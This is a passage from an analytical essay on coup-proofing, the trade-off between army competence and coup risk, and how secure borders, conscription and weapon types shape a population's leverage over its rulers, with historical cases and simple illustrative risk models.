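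Some measures against coups don't harm an army in this way. Quinlivan also included funding the regular forces adequately and encouraging their technical expertise. Well-paid officers have more to lose, and a pilot who is proud of flying may take less interest in politics. Because Quinlivan chose three governments that had survived, his cases show how coup-proofing works but not how well. Still, officers in both Syria and Iraq repeatedly overthrew governments during the 1950s and 1960s, and none succeeded between 1970 and the end of the century.

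### Four armies and a comparison of many wars

In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) compares North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war of 1980–88, to test whether guarding against coups makes an army fight worse. She looks at promotion, training, command and the flow of information in each army, which a government can arrange either to fight a conventional war or to prevent coups. She then examines each army's battles to see whether soldiers could use their weapons and terrain properly and whether different units could carry out complex operations together.

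South Vietnam had American money, advisers, aircraft and armoured vehicles, yet its army generally fought worse than the North's. President Ngo Dinh Diem promoted officers for loyalty, divided their authority and discouraged them from taking casualties. At Ap Bac in January 1963, about 350 guerrillas held off a much larger government force that had helicopters and armoured carriers, then slipped away at night. Diem had good reason to fear his officers. Paratroopers had tried to overthrow him in 1960, two pilots bombed his palace in 1962, and generals had him killed in November 1963.

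The North's leaders had worked with their commanders since the war against the French and had much less to fear from them, so they could let officers train hard and make decisions in the field. Talmadge also finds variation within the South's army. Its 1st Division, far from Saigon and close to the border with the North, promoted and trained men more like a conventional army, and it fought considerably better than most other divisions. The comparison is useful because the division had the same government and American ally as the rest.

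Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, when Iran's army was in disarray. The new revolutionary government had purged the Shah's officers and, that July, uncovered a plot among airmen and soldiers to overthrow it. Iraq had plenty of modern weapons and the advantage of surprise, but its forces took weeks to capture the border city of Khorramshahr and never captured nearby Abadan. President Saddam Hussein had filled the senior ranks with trusted men and kept tight control over their decisions. Iran recaptured Khorramshahr in May 1982.

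After Iran seized the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf, in February 1986, Saddam gave some of his generals more freedom, promoted more competent officers and greatly expanded the Republican Guard, which had begun as a force to protect the regime. The Guard rehearsed large operations in detail. In April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in less than two days, and it won several more battles before the ceasefire that August. Iran, by contrast, kept its regular army and the Revolutionary Guards apart throughout the war and often struggled to make them fight together.

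Iraq's improvement is probably Talmadge's best evidence, since the ruler, the population and the enemy stayed the same while the way he ran the army changed. But by 1988 Iraq was also using chemical weapons on a large scale and had American intelligence about Iranian positions, and Iran was exhausted, so better promotions and training don't explain the whole victory. Saddam also relaxed his controls selectively, and he later relied on a Special Republican Guard to protect him from threats that included the enlarged Republican Guard.

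In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) looked for the same pattern in a larger set of cases. They measured how far a state had divided its ground forces into rival organisations with what they call the effective number of organisations, which is 1 divided by the sum of each organisation's squared share of the troops. A state with a single army scores 1. A state with 20 per cent of its troops in a guard and 80 per cent in the army scores 1 ÷ (0.04 + 0.64), or about 1.5, and a state with two forces of equal size scores 2.

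"Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99" found that a state did worse on the battlefield the more coup-proofing it had done relative to its opponent. Comparing opponents is sensible because two badly run armies can fight each other for years without either collapsing. The paper's measure of coup-proofing covers parallel forces but not loyalty-based promotion or limits on training, and a country may have several ground forces for reasons unrelated to coups. There were also few interstate wars in those 33 years. The result supports Talmadge's account, but it can't show whether dividing an army weakens it or whether governments with weak armies are more inclined to divide them.

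### When a safer border favours a weaker army

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why a ruler might accept this damage. Let *c* be the army's competence, from 0 for a useless army to 1 for a fully competent one. Let *t* be the yearly chance of an invasion that a useless army would lose, and *k* the yearly risk of a coup from a fully competent army. Suppose that a more competent army reduces the danger from invasion, and increases the danger from a coup, in direct proportion to its competence. Ignoring the small chance that both happen in the same year, the ruler's risk of losing power is:

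Ruler's yearly risk = *t*(1 − *c*) + *kc*

Suppose *k* is 0.15. This is a high figure, chosen to make the differences easy to see.

| Chance of invasion (*t*) | Army | Risk from invasion | Risk from coup | Ruler's total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Useless (*c* = 0) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | Fully competent (*c* = 1) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | Useless (*c* = 0) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | Fully competent (*c* = 1) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

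The ruler is better off with a strong army if the neighbour is dangerous, but with a weak one if the border is safe. Rewriting the formula as *t* + (*k* − *t*)*c* shows that extra competence helps the ruler only if *t* is greater than *k*. At *t* = 0.05, a ruler with a useless army has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, compared with 20 per cent for a ruler with a fully competent one.

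A safer border can therefore lead a ruler to shift towards regime defence even if nothing has changed inside the country. The border might be safer because of mountains, an ally, a norm against conquest or a weapon so easy to use that even weak troops can stop an invasion. Fazal gives the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to hold his borders. But his low *t* depended on what his neighbours were willing to do, and in 1996 and 1997 rebels supported by Rwanda and Uganda crossed the country in about seven months and drove him out.

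By the same arithmetic, a smaller foreign threat can make conquest more likely. When *t* is 0.20, the ruler chooses a fully competent army and nobody conquers the state. When *t* falls to 0.05, the ruler chooses a useless army, and the yearly chance of conquest rises from zero to 5 per cent.

This result depends on the model being linear, which pushes the ruler to one extreme or the other. Real rulers usually choose something in between, perhaps because a moderately competent army isn't yet very dangerous to them. If the coup risk instead grows with the square of competence, the ruler's risk is *t*(1 − *c*) + *kc*², which is lowest when *c* is *t* ÷ 2*k*. When *t* falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the ruler reduces competence from about 0.67 to 0.17, and the chance of conquest falls from about 6.7 to 4.2 per cent. The country is safer, but the chance of conquest falls by only about three eighths while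 the threat falls by three quarters, because the ruler weakens the army in response.

I would expect the more modest result to hold more often if this were the whole story, but both versions leave out deterrence.

A neighbour that sees a useless army may become more willing to invade, so *t* can rise as *c* falls. This gives the ruler a reason to make the army at least look capable, and parades are a cheaper way to do that than exercises.

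### Does a foreign threat make soldiers loyal?

The illustration treats *k* as fixed. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this kind of reasoning is flawed. Officers who overthrow a ruler during a foreign threat must then deal with the enemy themselves. The stronger the enemy, the less attractive the ruler's job becomes, so a serious outside threat should make the army more loyal.

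In the model, *k* therefore falls as *t* rises. Suppose it falls linearly from 0.15 at *t* = 0.05 to 0.08 at *t* = 0.20. A ruler with a very dangerous neighbour (*t* = 0.20) can now build a fully competent army and face a yearly risk of 0.08 instead of 0.15. At *t* = 0.05 nothing changes, and the ruler still prefers a weak army.

The ruler is now worst off when the threat is moderate. When *t* is about 0.12, *k* is also about 0.12, and the ruler faces that risk with any army. A threat of this size makes a weak army dangerous but is too small to keep a strong one loyal. Restrictions on officers are likely to be most valuable to a ruler at this level of threat, and a mistake about its size does the most harm. Officers who expect tighter restrictions in quiet times have a reason to exaggerate the danger. The ruler knows this and may disbelieve them even when they are telling the truth, which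 is one reason to pay for a separate intelligence service.

Some statistical evidence supports the argument. In an erratum to their article, McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge, who found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, and Arbatli and Arbatli, who found the same even for international crises. These findings fit the idea that a foreign enemy encourages loyalty, but another possible explanation is that rulers who fear a coup avoid wars. South Vietnam fits the idea less well, since its officers kept overthrowing one another for more than a year after Diem's death while the communist threat was growing. They may have thought they could fight the war better than the people they replaced, or that the Americans would save them anyway.

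If McMahon and Slantchev are right, a safe border is more dangerous than the original illustration suggested, because when the foreign threat declines, a competent army becomes less useful to the ruler and its officers also have one less reason to stay loyal.

### Armies that stand aside

Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray its ruler without staging a coup, by refusing to shoot when a crowd fills the capital. If the ruler falls, a new government will need an army and may well keep his professional officers. Officers who owe their rank to the ruler's family or sect have much worse prospects, so they have more reason to fight for him. According to Paine, a ruler may fear a competent army mainly because it can survive without him.

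Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell this way in December 1989. In Svolik's account, a government rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest turned against him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days the new authorities had arrested him, and after a summary trial soldiers shot him and his wife. Svolik counts this as a popular uprising, which is reasonable, but the army's refusal decided the outcome. The distinction between the 205 coups and the 32 uprisings in his data is therefore less sharp than it looks.

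To include this in the model, suppose that a major uprising has a yearly chance of 0.10. A fully competent army would stand aside, whereas a useless but devoted one would, with the help of the police, keep the ruler in power. The ruler's risk becomes:

Ruler's yearly risk = *t*(1 − *c*) + (*k* + 0.10)*c*

With *k* at 0.15, a fully competent army now carries a total risk of 0.25. Even the ruler with *t* = 0.20, who faces a serious foreign threat, now prefers a useless army. This result depends heavily on the assumption that bad soldiers can defeat a crowd. They often can if the crowd is unarmed, but armed rebels are harder to defeat, so a ruler who expects an insurgency has more use for competent troops.

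Paine's argument also makes McMahon and Slantchev's less reassuring for a ruler. A dangerous neighbour may discourage generals from seizing power, since they would inherit the danger, but it is a much weaker reason for them to shoot demonstrators. The threat may even make standing aside safer for them, because any new government facing the same neighbour would be reluctant to dismiss its best officers.

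### Commanders a ruler can trust

Some regimes have a strong army and little risk of a coup. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, note that regimes founded by rebels tend to be extremely durable. To win a long war, a rebel leader has to give military commanders real authority. By the time they win, the leader and the commanders have dealt with one another for years, which makes promises to share power easier to believe. In the model, this lowers *k* without lowering *c*. North Vietnam fits this description well.

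Svolik explains why such promises are usually hard to believe. A dictatorship has no independent authority that can enforce an agreement between the ruler and his allies, and violence is always possible. The allies' only real protection is the threat to remove him. But a rebellion may fail, so they are reluctant to risk one over each small increase in his power. After several such increases, he may be too strong for them to stop. Joseph Stalin became that powerful, though most rulers don't.

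Svolik argues that regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council can help because members learn what the ruler is doing and can see whether he is keeping to the agreed rules. Allies are then less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding, and an attempt by the ruler to seize more power is easier to detect. Unlike splitting the army in two, the meetings don't make it weaker in battle. But they require the ruler to accept a limit on his own power, and many rulers would rather have a worse army. If machine forces lowered *k* directly, rulers would not have to choose between limiting their power and weakening the army.

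A ruler who escapes his allies' control is still vulnerable to everyone else. Svolik observes that such rulers usually lose power for reasons unrelated to their inner circle: a foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

### Guarding against insiders and against crowds

Protecting a ruler against one internal threat can also weaken protection against another. Greitens (2016) argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* that autocrats need different security forces to guard against coups than to guard against mass unrest. Several agencies that compete and spy on one another, with members from a narrow and trusted group, help prevent a coup. A single coordinated agency with members from all parts of society is better at preventing mass unrest, because its members can learn what people are planning and arrest a few organisers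 before a crowd forms.

She finds that divided and exclusive forces tend to use more violence against the public. Their agencies withhold information from one another and know little about the neighbourhoods they police, so they are more likely to punish people indiscriminately. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's government unified control of its competing agencies in the early 1950s and later recruited more native Taiwanese. Violence fell as surveillance improved, but the population was no freer because the police had become better at stopping opposition early.

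Greitens and Paine seem to disagree about whether a ruler should want security forces that resemble the population. Much of the difference comes from timing. An informer who grew up in a neighbourhood is very useful for learning about a protest before it happens, but a conscript from the same neighbourhood may refuse to fire once the protest is under way. A ruler could in principle recruit police from across the population and soldiers from a narrow group. The soldiers would then be reliable against a crowd but, if Talmadge is right, less effective against an invader.

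A single agency that holds all the intelligence also brings back the danger of a coup. South Korea's president Park Chung-hee relied heavily on his central intelligence agency to control the opposition. In October 1979, as protests spread in the south of the country, the agency's director shot him dead at dinner.

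## How secure borders affect a population's hold on its ruler

A ruler whose borders are safe needs fewer soldiers, less tax and fewer emergency laws. The population may have less to fear from this smaller state, but they may also have less to bargain with because the ruler needs them less. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how the country keeps its borders safe.

### Armies and the sea

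The classic argument that secure borders strengthen a people's hold on its ruler is Hamilton's *Federalist No. 8*, published in November 1787, when Americans were debating whether to adopt their new constitution. Hamilton wanted to persuade New Yorkers that the states would be freer as one country than as several. He argued that where invasion is rare, the army is small. It can help put down a riot, but it can't impose anything on the great body of the people, who neither love nor fear it. Where invasion is a constant danger, the government needs a large standing army, and soldiers gain standing while citizens lose it. People in districts that armies often cross get used to having their rights ignored. They come to see soldiers as protectors, then as superiors, and can easily come to see them as masters.

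Hamilton's example of a safe country was Britain, which was protected by the sea and a strong navy. It needed only enough troops at home to resist a sudden landing until the militia could gather. He thought that if Britain had been on the continent, it would have needed an army as large as its neighbours' and would probably have ended up under the absolute power of one man.

Hamilton wrote that fortresses and disciplined troops had made sudden conquest impracticable on the continent, and that a fairly small force on the defensive could wear down a much larger one. Territory was therefore relatively easy to defend on both sides of the Channel. But continental states relied on regular armies, which could also march on their own capitals, while Britain relied on ships. The German historian Otto Hintze likewise observed in 1906 that a navy is of little use against an enemy at home. Easier territorial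 defence thus helps liberty in this way only if it lets a state keep fewer troops on land. Making the border safe by adding troops has the opposite effect.

Hamilton also explained how standing armies spread. A weak state raises one first, to make up for its small population, and strengthens its executive to run it. Its larger neighbours start losing to it and copy it. This is Jervis's security dilemma, with the added domestic effect that the people of every state end up with a larger army over them. Hamilton's remedy was union, which would remove the borders between the states and leave the Atlantic to protect America as the Channel protected Britain. *The Philadelphian system* (2009), an article on the American Union from 1787 to 1861, describes the Union as a middle way between anarchy among states and rule from the top. It considers the republican theory behind the Union better than most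 later thinking about security, because that theory covers despotism at home as well as foreign war.

The political scientist Brian Downing compared several countries in *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992). Medieval Europe had many assemblies that could refuse a king money. Gunpowder armies then became much larger and more expensive, and Downing found that the assemblies survived where a state could fight without taking too much from its own people. England had the sea, the Dutch had trade, allies and land they could flood, and Sweden fought the Thirty Years' War largely at the expense of Germans. In Brandenburg-Prussia, which had no such advantages, the assembly granted the ruler money for a small standing army in 1653, and he later used troops to collect taxes without its consent. Poland's nobles kept their assembly but declined to pay for a strong army, which left the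 country open to partition.

An island country doesn't always have a small army. Oliver Cromwell ruled England in the 1650s with an army left over from a civil war. Japan faced almost no foreign enemies for more than two centuries after the early 1600s, yet a hereditary warrior class governed a largely disarmed population. Hamilton argued that the ruler of a safe country has no good pretext for a large army, but this matters only if somebody can make the ruler justify having one. The English Parliament could do this after 1689, because the Bill of Rights made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

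### Fewer emergencies

War also changes what people will put up with. Hamilton thought it naturally strengthened the executive at the expense of the legislature, and that even nations devoted to liberty would eventually "become willing to run the risk of being less free". These pressures arise less often in a country that seldom expects invasion.

Switzerland came under emergency rule despite the protection of its mountains. In August 1939, its parliament gave the government power to override the constitution, and the government kept using emergency decrees for years after the war ended. In 1949, voters narrowly approved a proposal to restore their normal rights. Emergency rule ended because the government, which opposed the proposal, couldn't block a popular vote.

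An attack can also cause an emergency without threatening the country's independence. Japan had no realistic way to conquer the United States after Pearl Harbor, but the American government still interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. Terrorism and rumours of a plot can have similar effects in countries that nobody is likely to invade. A determined ruler with safe borders therefore has one less excuse for special powers, but still has several others.

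### Rights in exchange for taxes and soldiers

The sociologist Charles Tilly described how war could improve a population's position. European rulers fighting one another needed money and men, which their subjects resisted providing. Rulers used force where they could, but force was expensive, so they also bargained. Over several centuries they made concessions on parliaments, courts and eventually pensions in return for taxes and service.

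Another sociologist, Stanislav Andreski, defined the military participation ratio as the number of people a state uses for military purposes divided by its total population. When Switzerland mobilised in September 1939, it called up about 430,000 men from a population of 4.2 million, a ratio of roughly 10 per cent. Andreski expected a high ratio to reduce inequality, because a ruling class that depends on many armed men has to keep them reasonably content.

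In *Forged Through Fire*, Ferejohn and Rosenbluth trace this bargain from ancient Athens to the present. According to the summary in NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, Rome built a large infantry by extending citizenship to more and more people. Medieval armies relied on heavy cavalry and needed few peasants, so power stayed with the aristocracy. Gunpowder weapons brought back large infantries, and elites had to concede some rights to the men who served in them. The American military began actively recruiting black soldiers only when it ran short of men midway through the Second World War, and black voters became more important to politicians afterwards.

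A ruler who wants somebody's service can go without it, force the person to provide it, or offer something in return. The most that people can get by bargaining is therefore the cost to the ruler of the cheaper alternative:

Largest possible concession = the lower of (cost of going without, cost of using force)

Suppose that fighting without a mass army would cost a ruler the equivalent of $10 billion, while forcing men to serve would cost $4 billion. The men can hold out for concessions worth up to $4 billion. If a safer border reduces the cost of fighting without a mass army to $1 billion, they can get no more than $1 billion. Better secret police could have the same effect by reducing the cost of forcing men to serve. A population can lose bargaining power through changes at the border or at home, even if the ruler becomes no crueller.

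*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign competition matters this much, arguing that leaders try to maximise their resources whatever its level because they also have rivals at home. If so, a ruler with safe borders still wants the population's money, if only for palaces and bodyguards, and taxpayers keep some of their bargaining power. They lose much more of it if the ruler can rely on oil revenue. The European history also may not apply elsewhere. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, points out that states outside Europe formed much faster and under heavy outside pressure. A new government that receives weapons and money from a foreign patron can skip much of the bargaining that Tilly described.

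### Conscription and the vote

If military service earns rights, men should be more likely to get the vote in countries that conscript them. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using records that begin in 1817. They started with 9,480 country-years, each covering one country in one year, and removed those in which all adult men could already vote. This left 1,371, and in 47 of them a country extended the vote to men from more social classes. The earliest case was Portugal in 1834 and the latest was Brazil in 1985. They estimated the chance of such an extension in a given year, allowing for income, economic growth, the size of cities, rural inequality and revenue from oil and minerals.

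| Yearly chance that more men get the vote | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the figure for conscription in wartime differs significantly from the others. At these rates, a country with conscription has about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, compared with 9 per cent during four years of peace.

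Governments that conscript men might extend the vote to them because they think it unfair to send men to die without it, or because they are afraid of armed men. If they are afraid, conscription should have the greatest effect on voting rights just after a war, when the soldiers are free to turn on the government. It should also lead to wider reforms, such as making the executive answer to parliament. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription led to democracy in general, even straight after a war, so they favour the first explanation, that governments give the vote in exchange for service. They also found no effect on votes for women, whom hardly any of these states conscripted. This makes it less likely that conscription and wider voting rights just happened to arrive together in reforming times.

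Forty-seven extensions is a small sample to divide among four situations, and countries did not introduce conscription at random. The vote also gives people less control than it sounds. All German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament in 1871, after the war with France, but they could not dismiss the chancellor, who answered to the emperor. The peacetime column is the relevant one for people behind a secure border, and it suggests that conscription without war gains them very little.

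Other researchers have looked for concessions in tax rates. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) recorded the top rate of income tax in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. *Taxation as Compensation*, in New Rambler Review, reports that the First World War pushed this rate up from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in the advanced economies that mobilised for it. Supporters of the increase argued that if the state conscripted the labour of the poor, it should also conscript the wealth of the rich.

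In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage compared changes in inheritance tax rates in countries that mobilised for mass warfare with changes elsewhere over the same years. They found strong evidence that mobilisation raised the rates and little evidence that extending the vote did. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about income tax in a paper discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She classed a war as a mass mobilisation war if more than 2 per cent of the population served.

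Much of this evidence comes from the two world wars, which hit many countries at once, so it is hard to separate the effects of mobilisation from those of everything else that happened in those years. The concession also wore off, and EuropeNow's review of the book *Taxing the Rich* notes that supporters of high taxes on the rich were increasingly on the defensive once memories of the wars had faded. Heavy taxes on the rich also do not necessarily make a government easier to remove.

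### Misrule without a foreign penalty

A foreign rival can punish a ruler for governing badly when the population cannot. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and the defeat helped convince Tsar Alexander II that a country of serfs could not compete with its neighbours. He freed the serfs in 1861. In 1905 Russia was losing to Japan while strikes spread at home, and Nicholas II conceded an elected parliament. A ruler with safe borders can steal from the treasury and neglect the schools for decades without facing such a defeat.

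However, foreign pressure alone doesn't determine whether rulers will give their subjects more freedom. It makes them want a stronger state, but they don't always think freer subjects would provide one. After Sweden defeated Peter the Great at Narva in 1700, he began drafting peasants into the army for life, and his new taxes tied the rest more tightly to their lords.

Occasionally a weak border helps people more directly. In 1688 opponents of King James II invited the Dutch ruler William of Orange to England, and he landed with an army. Many of the king's officers changed sides, and James fled. The English got their Bill of Rights the following year partly because their navy had failed to stop an invasion. But William needed Parliament's support and its money for a war with France, whereas Poland's invaders needed no such help from the Poles.

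### Militiamen and professionals

Two countries with equally safe borders can have quite different armies. Switzerland's constitution of 1848 forbade the federal government to keep standing troops, and the country still relies mainly on a militia. Conscripts train for a few months, return for short courses over the following years, and often keep their rifles at home. The army has no general in peacetime, and parliament elects one when it mobilises a large force, as it did in 1939.

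Hamilton considered whether free citizens could do without professional soldiers, as the republics of ancient Greece did. He thought modern people were too busy with farming and trade to become a nation of soldiers. The Swiss got around this by soldiering part-time, which is more practical in mountains because part-timers can hold a pass more easily than a plain. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, say that defensible terrain can encourage democracy by "leveraging each person's contribution to communal safety". An army of citizens might also protect them from their own government, which the mountains in Buterin's example could not do.

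A militia protects some citizens better than others. During a general strike in November 1918, the Swiss government sent troops, many of them from farming districts, into the cities, and soldiers shot three men dead in Grenchen. In Geneva in 1932, young recruits fired on a left-wing demonstration and killed 13 people. A militia would probably be a serious obstacle to a government that turned on the whole population, but it is much less help to a minority if the government can find soldiers who dislike them. The Swiss exchange of military service for political rights also left out women, who did not serve and could not vote in national elections until 1971.

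A professional army needs volunteers and money to pay them. Caverley observes in *Democratic Militarism* that wealthy democracies now prepare for war mostly by mobilising money rather than people. Citizens still have some hold over such an army if their representatives control its budget, as they do in Britain and the United States. A professional army also leaves most people free not to serve, a kind of liberty that conscription takes away. But where the government can pay its soldiers from oil revenue or foreign aid, the population cannot put pressure on it by withholding taxes or service.

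Ingesson and colleagues found no general effect of conscription on coups against democracies. People sometimes defend conscription by arguing that ordinary citizens in uniform would refuse to take part in a coup, and conscripts did help to defeat a revolt by French generals in Algiers in 1961. But Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its officers overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. The likely reason is that a conscript army still has professional officers, who make the plans, and conscripts may not know that an order they receive is part of a coup.

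### Training people to refuse

The American political scientist Gene Sharp proposed civilian-based defence, in which a country has no army and the whole population prepares to make it ungovernable for an occupier. Sharp observed that rulers depend on other people's obedience. An occupier needs clerks to process the taxes and railway workers to move the trains, and they can work slowly, lose the paperwork or stay at home. He listed 198 such methods. *Rethinking Nonviolent Defence for the 21st Century*, an essay broadly sympathetic to Sharp, stresses that people would have to plan and train in advance, in small groups that could act without a leader whom the occupier might arrest.

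None of these methods depends on the ruler being foreign. Germans used them in March 1920 against rebels from their own army, who had seized Berlin and installed the politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The regular army would not fight the rebels, so the government fled and supported a general strike. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and the workers there refused to cooperate. The German government printed money to pay the strikers, which made a disastrous inflation worse. It called off the resistance in September, with the occupiers still there.

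Civilian-based defence comes close to reversing the usual problem with armies, which is that a government can use the tanks it buys to protect the border on its own citizens. Training citizens to resist an occupier also teaches them how to resist their government. Martin, in *Social defence*, welcomes this as a way to empower ordinary people. Raqib (2026) argues that the organisations and solidarity civilian-based defence requires also strengthen democracy in normal times. *Rethinking Nonviolent Defence for the 21st Century* gives citizens' greater ability to resist their government as one reason why governments have shown so little interest. Sharp hoped to persuade officials that his system would be cheaper and less destructive than an army, but the same essay argues that they will adopt it only under pressure from churches, unions and other groups that start preparing on their own.

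The main evidence that unarmed resistance can work comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who counted 627 campaigns against tyranny, colonial rule or foreign rule between 1900 and 2019. The essay reports that more than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. But people may choose peaceful methods more often where the regime is already weak, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. The totals also combine campaigns against domestic and foreign rulers, so they are weak evidence of how well a trained population would stop an invasion. The success rate has fallen since 2010 as governments have improved their surveillance and become better at repressing protest.

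Unarmed resistance gives people power only over an occupier who wants something from them. An invader who wants farmland or an oilfield may prefer the inhabitants to leave. In the small, thinly populated areas that Altman describes, there is almost nobody to resist. Resisters also have to stay united, and the occupier can offer jobs to those who cooperate. After Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, people took down street signs and argued with the tank crews, and for some months the reformist leader, Alexander Dubček, stayed in office. Moscow pressured his colleagues instead, and by the following April they had replaced him.

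Most advocates therefore expect a country to keep its army and add civilian resistance. The essay acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to combine the two. Soldiers who see snipers kill their comrades are unlikely to be patient with unarmed crowds nearby.

### Mass armies without rights

The Soviet Union's experience in the Second World War suggests that mass participation in war does not lead directly to rights. The state put about 34 million people into uniform, more than one in six of its population, but Joseph Stalin made only some concessions. He let the Orthodox Church elect a patriarch in 1943, and officials often overlooked peasants who farmed collective land for themselves, though in 1946 the government ordered them to give the land back.

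Ferejohn and Rosenbluth acknowledge that Nazi Germany and communist Russia and China raised vast armies through fear, promises of economic benefits and national pride. They also argue that dictatorships often fail in long campaigns, but the Soviet army fought for almost four years and took Berlin.

Stalin would have lost the war without a mass army, but he could easily force soldiers to fight. He had informers and political officers throughout the army, and a soldier who proposed refusing orders could expect to be shot. Refusal would also have been a disaster for the soldiers, because the invaders were killing Soviet civilians by the million. So even though Stalin desperately needed his people, they could get very little from him in return.

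Russian soldiers had been in a stronger position in February 1917. Troops in the capital refused to keep firing at crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. He too had a mass army and a dangerous enemy, but he could not stop his regiments from acting together. But the soldiers had no way to hold later governments to their promises, and within a few years they were living under a one-party dictatorship.

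Military service gives people a hold on their ruler only if they can refuse it together and bear the consequences, and if they can enforce the bargain after the danger has passed. Soviet peasants had no means of enforcing it in 1946, whereas Swiss voters used theirs in 1949 to take back the powers their government had acquired in the war.

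## Which weapons and systems protect borders, rulers or both

If Switzerland replaced its reservists and their rifles with long-range missiles and a few hundred technicians, the border might be just as safe, but the government would need far fewer of its citizens. The equipment that defends a country therefore affects the contest inside it too. Four questions help to show which contest a weapon or system affects, and whom it favours:

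1. Can it reach people scattered through a city without destroying the place the ruler governs?
2. Does it pick out individuals, or only stop military formations?
3. How many willing people does it take to operate?
4. Who can afford it?

An invading army arrives in columns of vehicles, which the defender can attack with almost any weapon that is powerful enough. A ruler's internal challengers live among the people who pay taxes and run the trains, so shelling their neighbourhood kills people the ruler depends on and destroys part of the ruler's own city. Some rulers have done it anyway. In 1982 Hafez al-Assad's army destroyed much of the Syrian city of Hama to crush an uprising, and killed thousands of people. But a ruler who can find the few dozen people organising a protest doesn't need to shell anyone. Anti-tank mines don't help a ruler find them, and most need more than a person's weight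 to detonate.

The number of operators matters because each of them may refuse orders, as Nicolae Ceaușescu's soldiers did. A ruler is much safer with a system that a dozen loyal men can run, and machine soldiers and police might need even fewer operators.

### Cheap weapons and costly ones

George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) is the classic discussion of who can afford a weapon. Orwell thought the most urgent question about the bomb was how difficult it was to make. He argued that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or complicated, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

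Orwell classified weapons by cost rather than by whether they suit attack or defence. A cheap hand grenade is at least as useful for storming a trench as for holding one, and a costly battleship can guard a harbour. He thought cheap weapons helped people fight both their own rulers and foreign powers. He thought muskets made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes with success.

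George Orwell expected the atomic bomb, unlike the rifle, to favour powerful states over both weaker countries and their own subjects, because only three or four countries could make one. Two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, would tacitly agree not to use the bomb among themselves, and their subjects would lose all power to revolt. If bombs had been as easy to make as bicycles, he added, they might have brought back barbarism or ended the centralised police state.

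So far, Orwell has been right that nuclear powers would not conquer one another. But he didn't explain how the bomb would stop a revolt, since a ruler can hardly use it on his own capital. *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) remarked that Orwell foresaw no better than anyone else in 1945 what happens when a super-state collapses, as the nuclear-armed Soviet Union later did.

An expensive weapon can also need many operators. Athens built its empire with the trireme, an expensive warship that needed 170 rowers, mostly from the lower and middle classes. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post about weapons and popular government, suggests that Athens may have become democratic because it had to recruit these men. By Orwell's rule, the trireme should have favoured tyranny. Another commenter points out that longbows, pikes and guns had convincingly challenged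 mounted knights by about 1500, and asks why democracy did not follow. Orwell allowed for exceptions, but these are large ones. A cheap weapon gives people a chance against their ruler only if they can also organise, and a state with expensive weapons may still depend on many people to operate them.

### Seven systems compared

| System | Reaches scattered people without wrecking the place? | Picks out individuals? | Willing operators | Who can afford it | Mainly protects |
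|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | Small launch crews, with thousands of people behind them | A few states | Territory |
| Air defence | No | Only aircraft, missiles and drones | Trained crews | Most states, though the best systems are very expensive | Territory |
| Border fortifications | Only people who try to cross | Only at guarded crossings | Many guards | Most states | Territory, and the ruler if they keep people in |
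| Small armed drones | Yes | Yes | A pilot or small team for each | Almost anyone | Whoever has more of them and can jam the other side's |
| Camera networks with face recognition | Yes | Yes | Some desk officers, plus police to make arrests | National and many local governments | The ruler |
| Internet shutdowns | Yes, but they harm business | No | A few engineers | Governments with power over the networks | The ruler |
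| Encryption | It hides people and cannot harm them | No | Its users | Anyone with a phone | Whoever holds the keys |

Nuclear weapons can be a liability inside a country. When French generals rebelled in Algiers in April 1961, France exploded a nuclear device at its test site in the Sahara, and some historians think it did so partly to keep the device from the rebels. But nuclear weapons help a ruler whose challengers need foreign support. Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later, NATO aircraft bombed his forces while rebels advanced on his capital. NATO probably would not have intervened if he had been able to destroy a European city.

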